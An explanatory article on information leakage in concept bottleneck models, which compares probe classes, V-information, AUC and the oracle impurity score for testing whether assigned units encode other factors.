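# Choosing the probe when testing whether assigned neural units encode other factors

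## Assigned units, leakage and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of units, each of which computes a single number. In an ordinary network, nobody decides what each unit represents, and it is often hard to find out afterwards. Some designers instead start with a list of factors that people can name, such as "red wing" or "bone spur", and train one unit, or a small group of units, to represent each factor. The unit is then an *assigned unit*, and the factor is its *assigned factor*.

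The "red wing" unit may track wing colour very well and still carry information about the beak or the species. To test for this, researchers freeze the network and train a second model, a *probe*, to predict another factor from the unit's value. The result depends on the probe's strength, because a weak probe can miss information that a stronger one would find, and a very strong probe can find information that the rest of the network has no means of using.

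### The concept bottleneck model

The standard network of this kind is the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes it in the form that most later work adopts. An encoder *g* maps the input *x* to *k* numbers, one per factor, held in the *k* units that make up the bottleneck. A head *f* then maps the bottleneck to the task label, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the head receives no other information about the input. The paper presents one model that grades knee arthritis from X-rays through 10 clinical findings and another that identifies a bird's species, out of 200, through 112 attributes. The design is attractive because a radiologist can look at the "bone spur" unit, overwrite it if it is wrong, and see how the grade changes.

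There are three ways to train such a model. In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the factors and the head learns to predict the label from the true factor values, but at test time the head receives the encoder's predictions, which it was not trained on. In *sequential* training, the encoder learns the same way, and the head then learns from its outputs. *Joint* training fits both together by minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the factors. The result approaches an ordinary network as λ shrinks towards zero, and sequential training as λ grows. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues measured error rates of 19.9% for the joint model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 24.0% for the independent model. They note that joint training may modify the units to improve label prediction, which is also the reason to be suspicious of it.

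The form of the head's input matters as much as the training. A unit's raw output, or *logit*, can be any real number, and a sigmoid function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. *Soft* units pass on the logit or the probability, while *hard* units pass on only 0 or 1. The true answer to "does this bird have a red wing?" is a single yes or no, so a soft unit can carry much more information than the answer requires.

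Other methods assign roles differently. Concept whitening decorrelates a layer's axes and rotates them so that examples of each factor score highest along one chosen axis (summarised in Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*). Concept embedding models give each factor two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass the head a blend of the two (described in Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*). Gradient routing masks the learning updates so that chosen data can change only a chosen region of the network (introduced in Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient Routing*).

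### What counts as leakage

A *held-out factor* is any factor other than the one assigned to the unit being tested (the term is unrelated to held-out data). *Leakage* is information in an assigned unit about a held-out factor, or about the task label, beyond what the true value of the assigned factor gives. So if red-winged birds mostly have black beaks, a perfect "red wing" unit will predict beak colour fairly well without any leakage.

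*Entropy*, H, measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. *Mutual information*, I(A; B), is how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A on average. It is zero when A and B are independent.

Here U is the unit's value, C is the true value of its assigned factor, D is a held-out factor and Y is the task label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage about another factor as I(U; D) > I(C; D), and leakage about the task as I(U; Y) > I(C; Y). The distinction matters because the two have different causes. Joint training directly rewards the encoder for anything that helps predict the label. It rewards information about other factors only indirectly, for instance when that information serves as a backup for another,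 unreliable unit.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of leakage about the task in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained knee X-ray models with one factor at a time in the bottleneck and compared each with a head that received that factor's true value. For the tenth factor, the true value predicted the arthritis grade with a typical error of 0.80. The jointly trained unit reduced the error to 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten factors. The independent and sequential versions had errors of 0.79 and 0.75, close to that of the true value, so joint training appeared to cause the leakage.

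Mahinpei and colleagues tested for leakage about other factors on a toy dataset with three independent coordinates and a label recording whether at least two of them are positive. They trained a joint model with units for the signs of the first two coordinates and none for the third. They scored leakage by *AUC*, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each of the two units predicted the sign of the third coordinate with an AUC of about 0.75. Because the coordinates are independent, the true signs of the first two would have given 0.5. Adding a third unit supervised on the third sign did not remove all the leakage, and each unit still predicted the factors of the other two with AUCs above 0.6.

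A unit can predict its own factor accurately even if it also encodes other factors. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of simple synthetic images. Both predicted every factor and label almost perfectly. When they replaced the units' outputs with the true factor values, one model's label accuracy matched that of a head trained on true values, while the other's was 67 percentage points lower.

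### Parity from digits that are not there

The clearest case of leakage involves no joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues took a subset of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with equal numbers of odd and even digits. The task was to classify each digit as odd or even. The bottleneck had two units, one for "is a 4" and one for "is a 5". Neither the training data nor the test data contained any 4s or 5s, so the true value of both factors was "no" for every image. These values give no information about parity, so predictions based on them alone would be right half the time.

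They trained the encoder, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, on the factor labels alone, so parity played no part in its training. Then they froze it and trained a head of the same design to predict parity from the encoder's two probabilities. The head reached 69% accuracy on test data.

The true factor values never vary, so they share no information with parity, and the two soft units should share none either. An accuracy of 69% on balanced labels means that the two units together share at least 0.11 bits with parity, a modest amount out of a possible one bit.

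A classifier's score depends on how far the input lies from the decision surface, the boundary between "yes" and "no". Every image in this experiment lies on the "no" side, but those nearer the boundary get higher probabilities. Each soft unit therefore gives the image's position along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This preserves part of the layout of the data, which the head can use to predict parity. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by finding the single direction along which the images vary most. Position along that direction correlated with the "is a 4" scores at −0.72 and the "is a 5" scores at −0.67, and on its own it predicted parity with 86% accuracy.

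*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with four clusters of points at heights of roughly −2, −1, 1 and 2, labelled 0, 1, 0 and 1 respectively. The assigned factor is whether a point lies in the upper half, which gives no information about the label. A soft unit for that factor preserves the height, so the clusters stay separate. A head that classifies each point by its three nearest neighbours predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from the soft unit, but with 49.5% accuracy after a threshold made the unit hard.

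They also reran the parity experiment (they give the missing digits as 3 and 4, which doesn't affect the argument). Accuracy was 67.3% with soft units and 50.5% with hard units. With no digits removed, hard units rose to 59.6%. This rise is legitimate because knowing that a digit is a 3 or a 4 determines its parity. Those digits make up about a fifth of the images, and guessing gets half of the rest right. Soft units reached 64.2%, so only the 4.6 points above the hard units' accuracy are leakage. Comparing 64.2% with 50% would overstate the leakage about threefold.

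The amount of leakage depends on choices unrelated to the factors. In another synthetic task of Mahinpei and colleagues, the true factor values predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained bottleneck reached 95.9% when its units passed on raw outputs and 89.5% when a sigmoid was applied first. So sequential training removes the training pressure to leak, but the units can still carry extra information about the label. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a mitigation, which seems fair if that means reducing leakage rather than preventing it.

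Researchers disagree about whether hard units leak. Lockhart and colleagues hold that thresholding prevents leakage completely, and Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained hard models as free of it by definition. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write that hard units also leak, but less. They cite an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues predicted parity from binary factors defined by random planes through the data, and the prediction improved as they used more factors. Much of this disagreement comes from how leakage is defined. A long enough list of correct yes-or-no answers can identify almost any image, but that information is in the true values, so it is not leakage in the sense used here. A hard unit can leak only through its mistakes, for instance if most of the "red wing" unit's false positives are birds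 with black beaks. Each unit can leak only a little this way, at most one bit.

### Two auditors, one unit

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 used small networks and mostly toy data, but the problem they described is still open. In an October 2026 audit, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues trained linear probes on the soft units of a joint bird model and recovered the species 57.2% of the time. The best classifier they could train on the human annotations of the same 112 attributes reached 37.5%. The annotations are noisy, so not all of the 19.7-point gap is leakage.

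Researchers have not agreed on how to measure leakage either. Parisini and colleagues proposed one score for leakage about the task and one for leakage between units. Each is the amount by which a normalised mutual information exceeds its value for the true factors. The second score compares units with each other and does not directly test whether a unit predicts the true value of a held-out factor. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same two names but normalises the second score differently. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four designs and found more leakage in a concept embedding model than in a plain bottleneck (0.098 against 0.052 for the task). A design that predicts the label directly from the image scored almost zero, so a low score alone is not a reason to prefer a design.

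Researchers even disagree about whether leakage does harm. Espinosa Zarlenga defends some of it as benign, but *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, proves that the conditions he proposed do not guarantee that correcting a unit helps.

Scores that rely on trained probes can also vary with the choice of probe and between repeat runs. Makonnen and colleagues estimated leakage on synthetic data with three kinds of classifier and found that the size and stability of the estimate depended on the classifier. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. Parisini and colleagues report that an older score, which requires training a small network for every pair of factors, varies so much between repeat runs on the same model that it often fails to distinguish a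 model with leakage from one without it.

Noise is the lesser worry, since one can average over runs. Two perfectly steady probes can still disagree outright. In another of the datasets of Lockhart and colleagues, points with label 0 lie where the assigned factor is ambiguous, so the soft unit gives them middling scores, and points with label 1 lie clearly on one side or the other, so their scores are near 0 or near 1. Suppose one auditor tests this unit with a linear probe. The probe's output can only rise with the score or only fall with it. With half of the label-1 points above the middle group and half below, its AUC comes to 0.5, and the auditor reports a clean unit. A second auditor uses the three nearest neighbours, as Lockhart and colleagues did, gets 99.7% accuracy, and reports severe leakage. (Lockhart and colleagues regard this signal as honest uncertainty about the factor. It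 is still information that the factor's true value does not give: the hard unit managed 51.9%.)

Both auditors are right, because "this unit leaks" can mean that the information is present in the unit, that a reader of some stated power can extract it, or that the model's own head uses it. Any probe that beats the right baseline on fresh data establishes presence, but no failed probe can rule it out. A claim about extraction always needs to name the reader. Here a linear reader extracts nothing, as measured by AUC, and a nearest-neighbour reader extracts nearly everything. The theory of V-information defines "stated power" exactly. Neither auditor has learned anything about use, because neither has looked at the head. The parity experiment does show use, but only because the reader that reached 69% was the model's own head. The same score from an outside probe would have shown only that the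 information was present and that such a probe could extract it.

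## Usable information: what a probe score measures

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, argue for measuring information relative to what a reader can compute. They give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much Shannon information about its sender's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing about the plans from it. Their measure is V-information, where V is the set of models the reader may use, and when the reader is a probe, V is the probe class.

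A small invented unit makes the theory concrete. Let A, the assigned factor, be whether a bird has red wings, and let B, a held-out factor, be whether it has a black beak. Each is true of half the birds, and the two are independent. The unit's output U is a probability:

| Red wings (A) | Black beak (B) | Unit's output (U) |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.04 |
| yes | no | 0.96 |
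| yes | yes | 0.99 |

As a wing detector this unit is excellent, since a threshold at 0.5 gives the right answer for every bird. The beak shifts the output by only 0.03. Because A and B are independent, the true value of A gives no help with B, so anything that U gives about B is leakage. (Correlated factors need a subtraction first, for which *Conditional probing* (2021) supplies a conditional form of V-information.)

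### From log-loss to V-information

A probe *f* takes the unit's value *u* and returns a probability for each possible value of B. Its *log-loss* on one bird is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. The log-loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was one half, and 6.6 bits if it was 1%.

Xu and colleagues also let a probe run with no input, written ∅, in which case it returns the same probabilities for every bird. They then define two quantities. The *V-entropy* of B is the lowest average log-loss that the class can achieve without the unit, and the *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest it can achieve with it:

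H_V(B) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*[∅](B)]

H_V(B | U) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*[U](B)]

Here E is the average over birds, and "inf" is the lowest value that the class can reach or come arbitrarily close to. V-information is the difference:

I_V(U → B) = H_V(B) − H_V(B | U)

It is the number of bits by which access to the unit lowers the best achievable log-loss.

Xu and colleagues require V to satisfy *optional ignorance*, which means that a probe can always ignore the unit. For any set of probabilities that some probe in V can output, V must also contain a probe that outputs those same probabilities whatever its input, including no input. Suppose we take a logistic probe, σ(*wu* + *c*), where σ is the sigmoid function, but fix its slope *w* at 10 and fit only *c*. Its lowest possible log-loss on beak colour is 3.33 bits, while guessing 50/50 gives 1 bit, so the unit's "information"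 about beak colour would be −2.33 bits. Xu and colleagues prove that optional ignorance rules out negative values. It also guarantees a value of zero whenever U and B are independent.

Logistic regression meets the condition if it has an intercept, because setting its slopes to zero leaves a constant prediction. A decision tree meets it by giving every leaf the same probability. A nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts the label proportions among the neighbours does not meet it, but adding all constant predictors to the probe family fixes this.

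If V contains every possible function, V-information becomes ordinary mutual information. The reason is that any probe's average log-loss equals the Shannon conditional entropy H(B | U) plus a penalty, never negative, for the distance between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. An unrestricted class includes the probe that returns the true probabilities, so the penalty disappears. A restricted class may be stuck with some of it. As long as the class can express the overall frequency of B, its V-information therefore cannot exceed the Shannon information, and enlarging the class can only raise it. (Without that proviso, a larger class lowers both entropies, and their difference can move either way.)

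### One unit, several answers

Half the birds have black beaks, and every probe class below can express this base rate, so H_V(B) is 1 bit for all of them. The classes differ only in how much the unit helps them predict whether a beak is black.

Take logistic regression first. The four points are symmetric around 0.5, so the best curve passes through a probability of one half there, and only the slope *w* remains to choose. A positive slope helps with the birds at 0.01 and 0.99 and hurts with the birds at 0.04 and 0.96, by nearly as much. The average log-loss is

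½ log₂(1 + e^(−0.49*w*)) + ½ log₂(1 + e^(0.46*w*)),

which is lowest at a slope of about 0.13. The probe's outputs then run only from 0.484 to 0.516. Its log-loss is 0.9993 bits, so the V-information is about 0.0007 bits.

A tree with a single threshold and a freely chosen probability on each side does far better. It splits between 0.01 and 0.04. Below the split no bird has a black beak, so the tree predicts 0 and has zero loss. Above it two birds in three have one, so the tree predicts ⅔, with an average loss of 0.918 bits. Three quarters of the birds are above the split, so the conditional V-entropy is 0.689 bits and the V-information is 0.311 bits. The split has to be near one end, because a split at 0.5 would put equal numbers of black and other beaks on each side and provide no information. Making this unit hard would therefore remove the leak.

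The score can also be calculated for each bird. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) uses this pointwise version, which is the log-probability of the truth with the input minus the log-probability without it. For the one-threshold tree, it is 1 bit for birds at 0.01, 0.415 bits at 0.04, −0.585 bits at 0.96 and 0.415 bits at 0.99. The average is again 0.311 bits. The score is negative for the red-winged birds without black beaks because the tree's predictions for them would have been better without the unit.

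With three thresholds, every output gets its own leaf, the tree makes no mistakes, and the V-information is 1 bit. No class can give more, because B has only 1 bit of entropy. An intermediate class consists of all curves that never fall as U rises. The best of these curves equals 0 at the lowest output, ½ at the middle two and 1 at the highest, which gives 0.5 bits.

| Probe class | V-information (bits) | AUC | Accuracy |
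|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0007 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Tree with one threshold | 0.311 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Any curve that never falls | 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% |
| Tree with three thresholds | 1 | 1 | 100% |

How much usable information the unit gives about beak colour depends on the choice of V. Different classes yield almost none of the available information, a third of it, or all of it. More generally, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the presence of information from its linear decodability, and notes that decodability comes in degrees.

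Naming V takes more than the words "logistic regression". The limits on the weights belong to it too. Without limits, a logistic probe gets the full bit about wing colour from this unit, in the limit of ever steeper slopes. If regularisation keeps the slope at 1 or below, it gets only 0.30 bits. The form of the input matters as well. Suppose the auditor feeds the probe the unit's logit instead of its probability. The four values become −4.60, −3.18, 3.18 and 4.60, the beak now makes a proportionally larger difference, and the V-information about the beak rises from 0.0007 to 0.023 bits, some thirty times as much, from the same unit and the same kind of probe. (All these figures are for the unit read alone; a probe that also reads a second unit can score very differently.)

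A reader can also be limited by its input. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) shows that a reader that receives only a summary of a signal, and makes the best use of it, loses exactly the information that the summary discards. A reader that receives only whether U exceeds 0.5 therefore loses the entire bit about beaks.

### Why AUC and bits disagree

The logistic probe and the one-threshold tree have the same AUC, although the tree extracts more than 400 times as many bits. An auditor would call the unit moderately leaky with either probe if they reported AUC, but clean with the logistic probe if they reported bits.

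AUC depends only on the order of the outputs. When each output from a black-beaked bird is paired with each output from a bird without a black beak, the black-beaked bird has the higher output in three of the four pairs (0.04 against 0.01, 0.99 against 0.01 and 0.99 against 0.96) and the lower output in one (0.04 against 0.96), so the AUC is 0.75. A lead of 0.03 counts as much as a lead of 0.98, which is why a tiny but consistent shift can produce this score. Every rising logistic curve preserves the order, so training the probe affects its AUC only through the sign of the slope.

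Log-loss depends on the probabilities themselves, and the shape of the logistic curve limits which probabilities the probe can assign. A curve steep enough to separate 0.01 from 0.04 is practically at 1 by 0.96, where the right answer is "no", so the loss there is very large. The tree makes the same split but can predict ⅔, the true proportion, above it. A logistic curve cannot level off at ⅔, so the best compromise is to stay almost flat. The class of curves that never fall gets 0.5 bits while preserving the order of the outputs, so the order does carry substantial information about beaks, but the logistic probe cannot turn it into sensible probabilities.

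AUC and V-information can disagree even more sharply. The logistic probe with its slope fixed at 10 also has an AUC of 0.75, but its V-information is −2.33 bits if we ignore the optional ignorance rule. An overconfident probe fitted to too few examples can behave the same way on new data. It ranks birds better than chance, but its probabilities give a higher log loss than assigning 0.5 to every bird.

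When an auditor finds a fairly high AUC but nearly zero bits, a sensible next step is to refit with a nonlinear probe, such as a shallow tree, before concluding that the unit doesn't encode the factor. Scores in bits also need careful interpretation because their maximum depends on the factor. A beak colour that occurs in one bird in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so even a perfect probe could score no higher, and a score of 0.3 bits would be most of the maximum.

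### Direction and computation

Mutual information between U and B is the same in both directions, but V-information can differ. Suppose a one-threshold tree uses the bird's beak to predict which of the four outputs the unit gave. Without the beak, the four outputs are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits. Knowing the beak rules out two of them, so the V-information is 1 bit, compared with 0.311 bits when the tree predicts the beak from the output. Xu and colleagues connect this asymmetry to one-way functions in cryptography, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Leakage should be measured from the unit to the factor, because anything downstream takes the unit's value as input. Testing how well factor labels predict the unit's value therefore doesn't measure leakage.

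Applying a function to a unit's output can increase V-information, but it cannot increase Shannon information. The *data processing inequality* states this limit for any function *t*: I(*t*(U); B) ≤ I(U; B). The logit, for example, is a fixed formula that adds no Shannon information, yet it raised the logistic probe's score thirtyfold. A better-chosen function can raise the score much more. Suppose *t* swaps the two middle values, 0.04 and 0.96, and leaves the others unchanged. Low outputs now mean "no black beak" and high outputs mean "black beak", so the logistic probe's score for beaks rises from 0.0007 bits to 1 bit, and its score for wings drops from 1 bit to 0.0007 bits.

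Processing can increase usable information, which Xu and colleagues regard as a virtue of the theory. Decryption makes a message more useful to a person, and the layers of a neural network make an image more useful to a simple classifier, though neither can add Shannon information. This is a drawback for an auditor, because a low score from a weak probe describes only the unit as it stands, and one more layer of the network could make the score high.

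A unit trained to hide a factor from one class of probes can still reveal it to another. Xu and colleagues tested this on three datasets from fairness research, where the aim is to learn features that hide a sensitive attribute such as gender or age. They trained features to minimise V-information for one of three classes (a kernel smoother, which averages over nearby training examples, and networks of two and three layers), then tried to recover the attribute with each class in turn. Each class usually recovered least from the features trained against it. In one case, features trained against a kernel smoother looked evenly mixed when plotted, but a two-layer network still recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.857.

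### Estimating it from a sample

The definitions assume that one knows the averages over all birds and can find the best probe. An auditor has a sample and an optimiser. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate from *N* examples is close to the true value if the class is not too rich:

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2K√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

R_N, the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, measures how well the class can fit random noise and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. K bounds the size of the log-probabilities a probe may output. Shannon information has no such guarantee in general, and Xu and colleagues point out that its estimators do badly with high-dimensional data.

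The theorem establishes that a richer class needs more data for the same assurance, but its bound is too loose to be much use as an error bar. Suppose no probe in the class gives a probability below 0.01, the auditor has 10,000 examples, and 95% confidence is enough. The second term alone is then 0.36 bits, more than the one-threshold tree's score. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take about 13 million examples.

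In practice, researchers train two models, one with the input and one without, and compare their log-losses on held-out data. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad et al., 2024) used this method to look for shortcuts in datasets. One test used a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Fine-tuning a language model on only the words the two sentences share gave 0.289 bits of usable information, compared with 0.969 bits for the full text. Nearly 30% of the usable information was therefore in word overlap, which should be irrelevant to the task.

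Such an estimate can be slightly negative even though the true quantity cannot, so Zhang and colleagues treat anything under 0.01 bits as zero. This tolerance is reasonable, but the result still depends heavily on the choice of V. With a logistic probe, the wing unit's score for beak information would fall below the threshold if the probe reads probabilities (0.0007 bits) and above it if the probe reads logits (0.023 bits).

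A badly trained probe has too high a log-loss with the input, which makes the unit seem to encode less about the factor than it does. A badly fitted model without the input has the opposite effect. For a yes-or-no factor, the model without the input is a single frequency, which is easy to estimate well, so the probe's error is the main concern. Frey and Ethayarajh note that, for large models, training is not guaranteed to find the best model in the class. A low score may therefore reflect failed optimisation, and retraining the probe from several starting points is an easy way to check.

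A report of a probe score should state the amount of training data, because V-information doesn't account for it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) proposes a measure that does. It measures how much a representation improves the predictions of a reader who starts with prior beliefs and updates them on the examples seen so far. This improvement can be negative early on. With very little data, the paper's probes overfitted the rich vectors of the language model BERT, which then made less information available than a simple categorical distribution (one that just assigns a probability to each category). Under suitable conditions, as data accumulate, the measure converges to V-information for the class of models that the reader considers possible. Plotting probe score against the number of training examples shows the effect of data size and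 takes little extra work.

### The case for an unrestricted probe

One way to avoid the difficulty of choosing V is to leave it unrestricted. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, on the grounds that probing should estimate mutual information. A probe's log-loss is never below the true conditional entropy, so each probe gives a lower bound on that information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should always use the strongest probe available instead of preferring simple ones.

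Pimentel and colleagues also point out that BERT almost certainly turns different sentences into different sequences of vectors. This recoding is one-to-one, so the vectors hold exactly the same Shannon information about parts of speech, for example, as the raw sentence does. So would any other one-to-one recoding, however scrambled. They concluded that probing may in a sense not be well founded, and called for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

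Swapping the wing unit's middle values turns what anyone would call a wing unit into what anyone would call a beak unit. Yet an unrestricted probe gets 1 bit about wings and 1 bit about beaks from both versions, so its scores don't distinguish them. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of what scientists mean by "representation", describes the same problem in biology: with a sufficiently complicated decoder, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects.

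But treating the two versions of the unit alike is correct when the question is whether the information is present. Both reveal beak colour to a reader who knows the code, just as the encrypted message contains the plans. Someone who has to guarantee that no future reader could recover beak colour from the unit should want a test with this property. The objection does succeed against using an unrestricted probe to decide what a unit is *for*, or how easily the next layer could read it, because those questions require specifying a V.

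Whether information is present is also a less trivial question for an assigned unit than for BERT. The one-to-one argument relies on vectors long enough to give every sentence its own code. A single unit can hold much less, and a hard unit can hold only one bit. If the wing unit gave exactly 0.02 for every bird without red wings and 0.98 for every bird with them, it would hold no information about beaks, and no probe, however powerful, would find any.

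*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the common warning that when a probe can approximate any function, a positive result may come from the probe's own power and not from the representation. Unless it arose by chance, a positive result on fresh data still shows that the unit contains information about the factor, because V-information is zero for every class of probes when the two are independent. But a powerful probe may perform a computation that no part of the network performs, so its success is weak evidence of how accessible the information is to later layers.

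Even with a well-chosen V, V-information doesn't show whether anything uses the information. It measures what the best predictor in V can extract, and the predictor a system actually uses may be a poor one. In an extreme case from *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), two systems have the same 1 bit of V-information relative to the same class, but one never errs and the other is wrong half the time.

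### Comparing representations

Because every score is in bits, an auditor can compare different units with the same probe class, different classes on the same unit, or a unit before and after a transformation. Frey and Ethayarajh recommend the framework for this reason. They also apply it well outside neural networks, finding that product listings on the marketplace Etsy held 0.143 bits more machine-usable information about an AI agent's choices after the release of ChatGPT than before. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses a version based on squared error to measure what text adds to a numerical forecast. If V consists of linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information is proportional to R², the share of variance explained. The wing unit's R² for beaks is 0.001, so by this measure too a linear reader would find almost nothing.

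Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use the theory to ask when two layers hold the same representation. They fit a map from the first layer's outputs to the second's and another in reverse, measure the share of variance each explains, and take the lower share as the similarity. The result depends on which maps they allow. They tried three increasingly broad families on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision models: rotations and reflections, the same with uniform rescaling, and all affine maps (a linear map plus a constant). Similarity rose with each broader family in every pair.

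That result was guaranteed if the fitting worked, since a larger family contains the smaller one's best map. It is more informative that, in fully connected networks, the standard similarity scores CKA and RSA closely tracked the share of variance explained by rotation and rescaling, with R² values of 0.937 and 0.912. Both scores compare the pattern of resemblances among inputs in one layer with the pattern in the other. SVCCA, another standard score, keeps only the main directions of variation and tracked that share less well, at 0.650. Researchers use these scores without mentioning a V, but reporting a CKA score seems to involve choosing a class of readers, and a fairly rigid one.

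An affine map from one version of the wing unit to the other explains 0.4% of the variance, so the two would look unrelated in a linear comparison but identical in one that allowed nonlinear maps. Almudévar and Ortega accept that no universal similarity score can exist and ask practitioners to choose V to suit the application. They also compare layers by passing one layer's output through a fitted map into the fixed head of another network, which ties V to an existing reader. Their experiments cover only pairs of image classifiers of the same broad type, so it is still unknown how well the standard scores serve as proxies for usable information in language models.

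## Setting the baseline when factors are correlated

To measure leakage, an auditor has to remove the information about a held-out factor that a unit legitimately carries. The *true-factor baseline* measures this information by testing how well the true value of the assigned factor alone predicts the held-out factor.

### When chance is the right baseline

If two factors are independent, the true value of one is no help in predicting the other, so the baseline is chance, an AUC of 0.5. This holds in the toy dataset of Mahinpei and colleagues, with its three independent coordinates. Their jointly trained model with a unit for each sign gave these AUCs:

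| | Sign of x | Sign of y | Sign of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit for x | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Unit for y | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Unit for z | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In the off-diagonal entries, all of the AUC above 0.5 is leakage. Leaving z out of the bottleneck raised the other two units' AUCs for z to about 0.75 but hardly changed their AUCs for each other's factors (0.64 and 0.66).

Mahinpei and colleagues calculated these AUCs from the raw activations, without training a probe. This avoids fitting errors but fixes the direction of the relationship in advance. An AUC of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9, because a probe could reverse the order. In another version of the model, they added a unit with no assigned factor, and its AUC for z was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. The mean is close to chance, but the wide spread suggests that the unit carried a lot of information about z in some runs,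 with the direction varying between them.

Even in this dataset, the baseline for the task label should be above chance, because the label records whether at least two of the signs are positive and so depends on each sign. The true sign of x alone predicts the label with an AUC of 0.75, and the true signs of x and y together reach 0.875. The model with only the x and y units reached 0.999, so only the excess over 0.875 counts as leakage about the task.

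### What a clean unit scores when factors are correlated

Real factors are rarely independent. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) point to strong correlations among the attributes in CUB, the standard bird dataset. They also built synthetic data for which the baseline can be worked out by hand. They drew five numbers from a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.25 between every pair, and defined one factor per number by whether that number is at least zero.

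To find how often two of these factors agree, write the second number as 0.25 times the first plus 0.97 times an independent number of the same kind. Plotted against each other, the first number and the independent one form a round cloud with no preferred direction. Each factor depends only on which side of a line through the centre a point lies, and the two lines meet at an angle of arccos(0.25), about 75.5°. The factors disagree in the two wedges between the lines, which hold a share arccos(0.25)/π of the points. They therefore agree with probability

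1 − arccos(0.25)/π = ½ + arcsin(0.25)/π ≈ 0.58.

The AUC of a yes-or-no predictor is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives it classifies correctly. Both are 0.58 here, so a perfectly clean unit predicts each of the other factors with an AUC of 0.58. At a correlation of 0.75, which Parisini and colleagues used in one version of the three-coordinate data, the same formula gives 0.77, so a clean unit in that version scores higher than the leakiest assigned unit in the version with independent factors.

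When factors are rare, the baseline should use the two rates rather than the overall agreement. Two independent attributes that each occur in one bird in ten agree for 82% of birds, because most birds have neither, but the baseline AUC is still 0.5.

### The oracle impurity score

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned this comparison into a single score for a bottleneck with *k* factors. For every unit *i* and every factor *j*, they train a probe to predict factor *j* from unit *i* and record its AUC on fresh data in a *k* × *k* table, the *purity matrix*. The diagonal entries measure how well each unit predicts its own factor, and the off-diagonal entries measure how well it predicts the other factors. They build a second table, the "oracle" matrix, in the same way but with the true value of factor *i* in place of unit *i*. Its off-diagonal entries are the true-factor baselines.

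The *oracle impurity score* (OIS) measures the distance between the two tables:

OIS = (2/*k*) × ‖π(units, factors) − π(factors, factors)‖

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Since a working probe's AUC lies between 0.5 and 1, no entry of the difference can exceed ½. If all *k*² entries were that large, the norm would be *k*/2, so the factor 2/*k* scales the maximum to 1. The score is therefore twice the root-mean-square difference between the tables. For the three-coordinate table above, it is about 0.25.

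To test the score, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made two sets of artificial units for their five correlated factors. Each clean unit takes a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its factor is true and between 0 and 0.05 if it is false. Each impure unit takes its value from the same ranges, but each range is split into 16 bins, and the bin shows which of the other four factors are true. The clean set scored 4.69% and the impure set 22.58%. Three of four older scores showed no significant difference between the sets, and the fourth differed by less than half a percentage point.

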